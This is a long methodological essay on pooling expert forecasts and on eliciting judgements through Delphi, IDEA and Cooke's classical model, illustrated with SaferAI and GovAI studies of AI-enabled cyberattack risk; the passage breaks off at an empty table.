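Forecasters disagree about which average to use for extinction risk, where informed people's estimates can differ by several orders of magnitude. Supporters of averaging log-odds argue that the arithmetic mean wastes the information in very low estimates. If one expert says 10%, the mean is about 5% whether the other says 0.1% or one in a trillion, although an expert who says one in a trillion is claiming far stronger evidence of safety. One commenter on the essay gives the example of ten people estimating the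 chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. If nine say one in a hundred million and one says one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred, which would make buying a ticket seem worthwhile.

Another commenter replied with a case where the high answer is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in a hundred million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. These estimates are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

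The essay adds that low probabilities need not come from strong evidence. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin will give any particular sequence of 20 tosses a chance of about one in a million, while somebody who gives one sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know far more. Similarly, a very low estimate of extinction risk may only reflect that humanity has survived so far, while an estimate of 10% may reflect a specific mechanism that somebody has studied. But some people may also say 10% just to mean "unlikely".

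Another commenter built a simulation that favours averaging log-odds. A probability starts at 50% and drifts as information arrives, and each simulated expert sees it at one random moment. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so the average should give those answers more weight, as averaging log-odds does. He also notes that log-odds averages and medians consistently beat mean probabilities on single yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. For extinction, though, the starting point is probably far below 50%, so an answer near it, though extreme, may come from the expert who has learned the least.

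The strongest case for the mean concerns decisions. Suppose the blackout would cost $100 billion and a $1 billion programme would prevent it for a year. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is

$$\frac{0.01+0.1+0.5+2+10}{5}\approx \$2.5\text{ billion}$$

and the programme is worth buying. The median implies a loss of only $0.5 billion, so an official who used it would refuse. The 10% answer accounts for $2 billion of the $2.5 billion, but the median would be the same if that expert had said 1% or 90%. For a costly disaster, most of the expected loss can come from the possibility that the most worried expert is right, and the median discards how worried she is.

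This argument treats the experts' answers as the real possibilities. If they are instead noisy estimates of one underlying risk, the 10% answer may be mostly error, and the mean overstates the expected loss, but the geometric mean of odds understates it. With five answers this far apart, the average log-odds has a standard error of about 1.2, so the underlying risk could easily be anywhere from 0.12% to 1.4%. If we treat the error as normally distributed, averaging the probability over the whole distribution gives about 0.8%, twice the geometric mean of odds. The programme would then narrowly fail the test, with an expected loss of about $0.8 billion.

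The mean therefore seems the better default for deciding how much to spend on prevention when experts hold rival theories and nobody can say which is right. Averaging log-odds is better when experts share a theory and differ mainly in how they turn it into numbers. Many panels contain both kinds of disagreement. For these, an analyst can average log-odds among people who share a theory and then take the mean across theories. When the choice of formula changes the decision, as it does here, she should report both results and the individual answers.

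### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some estimates are so low that an error in the reasoning is far more likely than the event itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. If an estimate of 10<sup>−40</sup> replaced the lowest estimate from the blackout panel, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.41% to about one in four billion.

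Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why nobody should take such figures at face value. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe *X* only if the argument behind it, *A*, is sound. The full probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the overall risk, making it about a thousand times the report's figure. Even an estimate of zero in the report would not bring the overall risk below one in a million.

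A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Experts can also leave something out of a model. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

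Safety reports for particle accelerators have had such flaws too. One analysis put the risk that an earlier American accelerator would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. It relied partly on natural collisions in space not having destroyed the stars or planets we can see. Five years after the accelerator started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument gave too much weight to our survival, since nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but until then the accelerator's safety case had relied on a flawed argument. The original analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

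If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. A mistake in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for a mistake in their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

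Several independent safety arguments can justify a lower risk estimate than one argument can, because all of them would have to fail for the catastrophe to happen. According to the main safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, they would evaporate almost at once, and any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. If they didn't, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars, unless the holes grew too slowly to threaten the Earth. Having more experts repeat one argument doesn't lower the estimate in this way, because any flaw in the argument would affect all their judgements.

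The floor matters most when the pooled estimate is very small. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the blackout estimates is wrong, and the yearly risk would be 2% in that case, the floor adds 0.1 percentage points. This raises the extremized pool from 0.026% to about 0.12% but leaves the mean at about 2.5%. The analyst can also apply a floor to each expert's answer before pooling. Raising the physicist's 10<sup>−40</sup> to one in a million would make the panel's geometric mean of odds 0.16% instead of one in four billion.

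She should add a floor only to answers that assume the expert's argument is sound. An expert who says 0.01% may already have allowed for the chance of being wrong, and adding a floor would then count the same doubt twice.

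## Procedures for questioning specialists

The way an organiser questions a panel affects how good each answer is and how much error the answers share. Three well-known procedures, Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model, differ mainly in when the experts learn what the others think and whether more accurate experts are given more weight.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, such as RAND's on atomic bombs, experts revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary of the whole panel's answers. Suppose an organiser wants to estimate how many of a country's hospitals ransomware will shut down next year. Five experts privately answer 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60. The organiser sends them all the median of 10, the spread and the experts' reasons, without names. The experts then answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the organiser reports the final median.

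Only the first round of answers is independent, because everyone then sees the same summary. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague and lets them change their minds without embarrassment, but mistakes can still spread.

The experts' reasons can matter more than their numbers. Suppose the expert who said 60 knows that dozens of hospitals depend on one software supplier, so a single attack could close them all. If the others read this, they have good reason to raise their estimates. If they see only the numbers, 60 looks like a mistake, and the expert who gave it may drop towards 10. The panel would then agree more closely, but its final estimates would no longer reflect what that expert knew. An organiser can guard against this by reporting the first-round answers next to the final ones.

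### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question and make an estimate alone. They then discuss everyone's first estimates as a group. Each expert makes a second estimate in private, without having to agree with the others, and the organiser combines these second estimates.

The discussion makes people's estimates less independent, but it lets them share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. An expert who counted only hospitals that closed completely may learn that others counted any hospital that cancelled operations. The most talkative person may sway the group, as in the chat experiments by Becker and colleagues. Making the second estimate in private reduces the pressure to conform, but it can't undo the influence of what people have heard.

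*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. Superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. The experts make both rounds of estimates in their own time, because one risk model can contain tens of quantities.

IDEA also sets the order in which an expert estimates a number. She gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally her confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

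Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. A simple method is to stretch each range in proportion to the change in confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 20 hospitals and she is 60% sure that the number lies between 10 and 40, her 90% range would extend one and a half times as far on each side of 20, from 5 to 50.

Combining experts' ranges is easy to get wrong. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number is between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it is between 90 and 100. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 50 to 60, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give each outcome produces a range from about 10 to 100. In 18 of 33 expert studies, ranges made by averaging endpoints fitted the true answers so badly that a well-calibrated source would do as badly less than 5% of the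 time (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst who taught at Delft University of Technology, developed a procedure for testing experts before relying on their judgements. The organisers write *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts don't. The organisers of a panel on hospital ransomware might ask how many hospitals reported a data breach last quarter, if the figure is not yet public.

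Experts answer the seed questions and the real questions in the same form, usually by giving three values called the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives 5, 20 and 50 hospitals thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is below 5, an even chance that it is below 20, and a 5% chance that it is above 50. The experts need not see each other's answers at any stage, so an organiser can interview them separately to keep them from influencing one another.

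The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. To measure how far an expert's record departs from this, the analyst calculates

$$G=2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}$$

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *G* at least this large through bad luck. Analysts find it from a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

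The second score, *information*, rewards narrow ranges. For each question, it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the whole scale that interval *j* takes up. The scale is slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88, and one who gives 18, 20 and 22 scores 2.60. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

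Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. The first four numeric columns show how many true answers fell in each interval.

| Expert | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 43% |

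Ben's narrow ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once. Suppose the real question is whether ransomware will shut more than 50 hospitals next year, and Ana says 20%, Ben 60% and Chloe 5%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 28%, while performance weights of 0.57 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 0.43 for Chloe give about 14%.

The weights depend mostly on calibration because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Colson and Cooke say that calibration scores typically vary over about four orders of magnitude in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions. Even without the cut-off, Ben's weight would have been only about 0.5%, although he had the highest information score.

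Strict weighting can leave very little pooling. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted pool had exactly the same scores as the single best expert.

### Tests of performance weights

Experts differ in accuracy. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. It is harder to establish whether experts who score well on some questions also score well on others.

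When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, the weighted pool beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. This test favors the weighted pool, so they also set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten seed questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing eight. On this second test, the weighted pool won in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its combined score (calibration times information) was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the first test.

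The weighted pool's gain over the equal-weight pool came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, it scored about twice as high on information, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. This trade-off might suit someone planning hospital budgets, but it is less attractive to someone worried about a catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the worst outcomes.

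Earlier tests gave conflicting results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found in 2008 that weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time, reset the weights and tested the pool on the removed question.

Cooke argues that this test is biased against weighting, and illustrates the bias with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights, so the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives tails only 32%, and the analyst tests it on the tail that was removed. Likewise, if the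 analyst removes a head, the pool gives heads only 32%.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible division of the seed questions to avoid relying on single questions. Weighting scored higher than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke then combined their own results with 40 of the earlier studies that did not overlap with theirs, and on Eggstaff's measure weighting scored higher in 54 of 73. This is good evidence that weighting usually raises the combined score. But Cooke invented both the method and the score, and people who care more about calibration than narrow ranges could reasonably choose equal weights.

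The results also vary widely between studies. When 80% of the questions were used to set weights, the weighted pool scored about 7.5 times as high as the equal-weight pool in one study and 0.44 times as high in another. Removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, suggests that one or two seed questions might be enough to predict whether weighting will help. Colson and Cooke advise caution because weights based on so few questions are unstable.

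The most serious objection to using seed questions for an unprecedented event is that they may test the wrong skill. An expert who knows last quarter's breach figures may have no special insight into an attack that nobody has seen. Ten questions about ordinary quantities also can't show whether she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### Preparing the questions

An organiser has to prepare the questions carefully whichever procedure she uses. Nobody can score answers to "Will AI make ransomware much worse?" because experts can disagree about what "much worse" means. A better question specifies dates, a threshold and a source that settles the answer: "How many of the country's hospitals will cancel all planned operations for at least 24 hours because of ransomware between 1 January and 31 December 2027, according to the health ministry's incident register?"

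A study at a cyber defence exercise in Estonia shows how much wording can matter. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) asked 15 participants how often attackers would manage to run their own code on the defenders' machines. For the one scenario the researchers could check, a formula fitted to the experts' answers predicted about 80% success, but the attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts (33%).

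The questionnaire did not define an attack precisely. If the experts meant a single run of an exploit, they greatly overestimated the attackers' chances, but if they meant repeated attempts until something worked, they were too pessimistic, because the attackers broke into each of the seven types of system at least once. The prediction also assumed that attackers could log on as ordinary users of the target service, but some services did not allow this. For attackers without that access, the experts' formula gives 52%, which is much closer but still too high for single attempts.

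Holm and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the better experts. That could not have corrected this estimate to 33%, because all 15 answers for the scenario lay between 50% and 99%. The success rate also ranged from 6% to 78% across systems, so the three factors in the questionnaire left out something important. When the researchers asked what was missing, no two experts named the same factor.

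A supplied *baseline*, such as the number of hospitals shut down last year, saves experts from guessing facts they could look up. It also gives the panel a known starting point, which the analyst needs to combine independent evidence. But if the baseline is wrong, everyone may err in the same direction. Murray and colleagues tested whether a specialist would notice such an error. They sent a security expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and an honest mistake may be harder to spot than a deliberate one.

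Experts should give ranges as well as best guesses. "About 20" could mean 18 to 22 or anything from 2 to 200, and the difference matters when the analyst combines the answers. Some participants in Estonia asked to give probability distributions instead of single figures. But many specialists have never stated a 90% range, so Murray and colleagues give them short practice exercises first. If only five of an expert's ten practice ranges contain the right answer, she can learn to give wider ranges before the real questions.

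### Finding good security experts

Recruiting specialists by reputation may not find the well-calibrated ones. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance (2014)* compared possible signs of skill with measured calibration in four cybersecurity surveys, with 271 participants in total. People who thought they knew more than others tended to be more experienced, but neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration.

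Agreement with the other experts was a better sign of calibration, but the average correlation was a modest 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. Agreement is also misleading when all the experts share an error, as those in Estonia may have done. Seed questions test accuracy more directly, and they are easier to write in security than in many other fields because new figures on vulnerabilities and breaches appear all the time.

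Security researchers were using Cooke's method more than a decade ago. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) applied it to 24 attack scenarios. Depending on the defences, the weighted panel put the success rate at 15% to 67% against servers and 43% to 67% against users' own machines. In another study, the same researchers asked how long a professional tester would need to find a serious, previously unknown flaw in software. The panel thought the tester would have at least an even chance of finding one within two weeks in all 16 types of project considered.

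A later experiment had a much lower success rate. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, ran 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits. Eight (0.7%) succeeded, all with the same exploit. This doesn't refute the panel, because the experiment tested attacks by novices who can't adapt their tools. But it shows that an estimate of "the success rate of attacks" means little unless the question specifies the attacker's skill.

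### Splitting a risk into parts

An organiser can ask experts for the total risk or split it into parts and ask about each one. Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, split it in a six-step method:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they keep a small set based on past incidents, plausibility and the ways AI could help.
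2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, mainly from historical data, and have a specialist review them.
4. Choose a measurable indicator of AI ability for each part. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
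5. Use IDEA to ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to estimate the total risk.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack hospitals four times a year. They get in 30% of the time, spread through the network in half of those cases, and then manage to lock the files 60% of the time. Each success costs $2 million. The expected yearly damage without AI is

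$$50\times 4\times(0.3\times 0.5\times 0.6)\times \$2\text{ million}=\$36\text{ million}$$

If the experts think that an AI model would raise the number of attempts from four to six and the chance of getting in from 30% to 45%, the estimated damage rises to $81 million. Each change multiplies the estimate by 1.5. Better protection at the point of entry could undo the increase in the chance of getting in, but not the increase in attempts.

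Because the experts give ranges for every part, the analyst calculates the total by simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges and works out the total. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst can estimate probabilities, such as a 10% chance of more than $200 million in damage. Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert keeps that expert's assumptions together and avoids the false precision that comes from averaging the ends of ranges.

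Splitting a risk into parts takes time, and Murray and colleagues say one complete risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they don't ask how much AI helps with attack stages that already succeed more than 85% of the time.

### Asking for the total directly

Asking experts directly for the total damage may produce a more accurate estimate, because they can allow for effects that the organiser's model leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, hospitals will spend more on defence. The calculation above ignores both effects. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also warn that it probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

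Omitting a route has a similar effect. If attackers can get in by deceiving staff 20% of the time or by exploiting a software flaw 10% of the time, and try both independently, they get in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, of the time. If the list leaves out a third independent route that works 10% of the time, the true figure is 35%. An expert who knows how often attackers get into hospitals could have given a good estimate without listing the routes.

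Errors in the parts also multiply. Suppose estimates of four parts are each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If every estimate is twice too high, the total is 16 times too high. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of three would be more accurate in both cases, so splitting helps only if experts estimate the parts much more accurately than the total.

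The main argument for splitting a question into parts is that it can show where experts differ. Suppose one expert estimates the yearly damage with AI at $40 million and another at $80 million. These totals alone give the organiser little to investigate. If the experts' answers to the separate questions differ only on how many attacks each group will attempt, she knows which evidence to collect. Separate questions can also reveal that two experts had different attacks in mind.

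But experts can agree on the parts of a model and still disagree about how they fit together. Two experts might accept every number in the hospital example while one of them thinks the whole calculation is wrong because hospitals will adapt within months. The organiser's choice of model would then hide their main disagreement. She can reduce this risk by asking the experts to criticise the model before they fill in the numbers. Murray and colleagues also warn against splitting the problem into too many small steps, because experts may imagine different mechanisms for each step, and their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen.

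Little direct evidence shows which approach is more accurate. Defenders of splitting cite three studies from 1988 to 1996 that found better estimates when people answered narrower questions, but these studies are old and may not apply to a long chain of steps in a cyberattack. Karlzen, Bengtsson and Hallberg, in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, cite research in which people agreed more closely when they rated a threat's probability and severity separately than when they rated its overall risk. As with Delphi, closer agreement does not necessarily mean that the ratings were more accurate.

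Until somebody compares the two approaches on questions with known answers, an organiser can ask experts for both a direct estimate and estimates of the parts. If the parts multiply to $81 million but the same experts directly estimate $300 million, she can ask them to explain the gap. They may name a route that the model leaves out, or realise that their direct estimate was a guess.

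## Studies that asked security researchers to estimate AI-enabled cyber risk

SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have both asked experts to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. SaferAI's experts discussed their answers before revising them, while GovAI's experts worked alone.

### SaferAI's pilot workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that tried out the IDEA procedure. In the scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group, once inside, successfully develops and deploys its malware. They assumed the group could use an AI model without being blocked by its safeguards.

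The organisers supplied a baseline 25% chance of success for a group without AI, taken from professional forecasters in a separate study. They described the AI model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF challenges that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five challenges, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with AI if that challenge was the hardest the model could solve.

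Each challenge took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about it and writing down an estimate, five minutes reading and discussing each other's answers, and two and a half minutes revising their own.

SaferAI invited twenty people to join the panel and eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues report that the remaining seven answered every question, but their published data contain no answers from two of the seven after the second challenge, and they don't explain the gap. They excluded two of the seven for misreading the question, which left five. One participant was also a co-author of the paper.

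The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including people from the public and private sectors in each. The table gives the average answers of the five experts with a complete record, three in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human time on the hardest challenge the model can solve | Group A, first answer | Group A, final answer | Group B, first answer | Group B, final answer |
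|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 31% | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 44% | 42% | 29% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

On the hardest challenge, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in Group A, and 38% and 38% in Group B. The average of all five is 58%, and their standard deviation is 18.6 points. If the five answers were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 8 points. But people in the same group differed by at most 5 points, while the groups differed by 34. Once we know one answer from a group, the others add almost nothing. It is more realistic to treat each group as a single judgement, which gives an average of 55% and twice the standard error:

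$$\text{five people: }\frac{18.6}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 8\qquad\qquad\text{two groups: }\frac{23.8}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 17$$

Even 17 points understates the uncertainty. The usual 95% interval would run from about 35% to 81% for five independent answers, but for two answers this far apart it would be wider than the whole 0–100% scale.

Murray and colleagues report that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise the group's chance of success to between 40% and 65%. Of the panel's five final answers on the hardest challenge, three are above that range and two are below it, so the range is a compromise that matches no panelist's estimate.

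### Discussion or different people

The groups may have disagreed because of their discussions, or because their members differed from the start. The 33-point gap between the groups before they discussed the hardest challenge seems to favour the second explanation, but each group had already discussed four other challenges by then. On the first challenge, before any discussion, the gap was only about 5 points.

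Discussion influenced some people. One member of Group B wrote, on the last challenge, that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. In Group A, one expert raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing the other two's estimates of 55% and 60%.

The design can't separate the two explanations because the organisers didn't assign people to groups at random, and each person took part in only one group's discussions. With two or three people in a group, even random assignment could easily have put the optimists together.

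Other features of the workshop may have pushed all the answers up. The experts saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. They also started from a supplied baseline of 25%, and had little reason to go below it because access to an AI model could hardly make a criminal group less capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that Group B's answers could be the minimum uplift to expect. That is plausible if Group B was just cautious, but if the baseline or the order of the questions biased both groups, the true uplift could be smaller than Group B estimated.

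### What a benchmark says about a real attack

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether a model that succeeds on a benchmark would also help with a real attack. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would give them skill they lack. Its members also thought that the harder challenges closely resembled real malware development. Group B replied that each challenge is an isolated puzzle, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems, so a model could solve every challenge and still help little with an operation. Group B also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model effectively.

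Later tests weaken both of Group B's reasons. Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's 32-step network attack, which is a long series of connected problems. In RAND's retest, Claude Code solved every challenge from simple prompts, which suggests that using a model well no longer takes rare skill. But neither test had active defenders, and some of the experts doubted that a model would help attackers avoid detection. Group B may also have been right about the models of its time. In RAND's earlier trial, people with access to 2025 chatbots did little better than people without access.

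Some of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the question. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how good they were at using AI. They also asked whether "can solve" meant once or every time, and whether the model was allowed several attempts. A model may solve a task occasionally but far from every time, so two experts who agreed about everything else could give different answers if they interpreted "can solve" differently.

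Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some challenges take people a long time because they are tedious, and others because they require obscure knowledge. One expert thought the two-hour challenge needed less creativity than the 42-minute one and gave it a lower final estimate, 40% instead of 45%. The five experts' average estimate was nearly the same for both challenges, although one took almost three times as long to solve.

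Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTF challenges won't resolve this disagreement. They recommend measuring uplift directly by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. They also suggest studying why experts disagree about whether such challenges are a good guide to real attacks. Their conclusion seems right, because the five experts disagreed even though they all saw the same descriptions of the same challenges. Both groups would have used more scores of the same kind to support the arguments they already had.

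### From one step to a whole attack

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), covered complete attacks. It presented nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. The researchers followed SaferAI's six-step method and used Cybench and BountyBench to measure AI ability.

Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a moderated discussion in between. SaferAI also had language models act as experts, to estimate many more quantities than the human panel had time to consider. A simulation then combined the estimates for the separate steps into a distribution of yearly damage.

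The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 25% chance of success can rise at most fourfold, while the number of attacks has no such limit.

Suppose criminals make four attempts a year and succeed 25% of the time. One expert thinks AI will raise these figures to six attempts and 40%, which would multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. Another thinks they will rise to 40 attempts and 60%, which would multiply it by 10 × 2.4 = 24. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, mostly because the experts disagree about the number of attempts (a factor of about 6.7) rather than the chance of success (a factor of 1.5).

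A benchmark gives experts some evidence about whether a model can help with a technical step, though small disagreements about probabilities can still multiply over a long attack. It provides very little evidence about how many people will become criminals or how many more companies existing criminals will attack. If those two numbers account for most of the uncertainty, better benchmarks will reduce it only slightly, and evidence about how criminals behave would be more useful.

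The experts also disagreed more on harder benchmark tasks, just as the two groups in the pilot did. This makes the estimates less useful for looking ahead, because the hardest tasks represent the most capable models.

Murray and colleagues found that the experts varied a lot in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty. This can affect the result as much as their best guesses do. Suppose eight of nine experts are certain that yearly damage will be $80 million. The ninth also thinks $80 million is most likely but allows a 5% chance of $10 billion. If the simulation draws equally from all nine, the expected damage is about $135 million, which is $55 million more than if the ninth had agreed with the others. The ninth expert may have noticed a real danger or may simply tend to give wide ranges, and the simulation treats both cases the same way.

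In the models, the best AI systems of the time already increased the total risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack. The modelled risk rose much further once AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. Since the human panel covered only one kind of attack, the wider comparison depends heavily on the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and say they published them mainly to give others specific numbers to dispute.

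### GovAI's survey on computer worms

GovAI studied a single kind of disaster, an attack by a computer worm. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya destroyed or locked data on hundreds of thousands of machines. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

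Both worms depended on leaked tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits" and argue that the need for them is the main obstacle to releasing a worm of this kind. An elite exploit can remotely take control of very common software without the user doing anything, and very few people can develop one.

They asked how much the risk would rise if AI removed this obstacle. Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 found that, with access to the best AI models, 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

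The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. Thirteen superforecasters and eight security experts answered in July and August 2025, although two experts completed only a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered. Participants received about $700 on average, compared with $200 for those who could accept payment in SaferAI's pilot.

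Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' own estimates to avoid influencing their answers. They could not discuss their answers with each other or the authors. The organisers had tested the wording of the questions on a few people beforehand and revised it twice.

### The model and its assumptions

The risk model sorts possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, it multiplies two probabilities. One is *c<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that a member of the class is able to launch a damaging worm within a year. The other is *w<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that at least one member of the class would be willing to do so if able. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then

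$$P(\text{at least one attack})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{5}(1-c_i w_i)$$

This is the formula for the probability of at least one success in several attempts, with a different chance for each class. Multiplying the result by the damage from one attack gives the expected yearly damage. Halstead and Righetti count only the first large attack in a year because it would change the chance of a second, perhaps by frightening companies into improving their security or by inspiring imitators.

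The report gives the median answers for capability and willingness if AI doesn't improve further. Putting them into the formula gives the yearly chances below. These are rough, because multiplying medians isn't the same as running the report's full simulation.

| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
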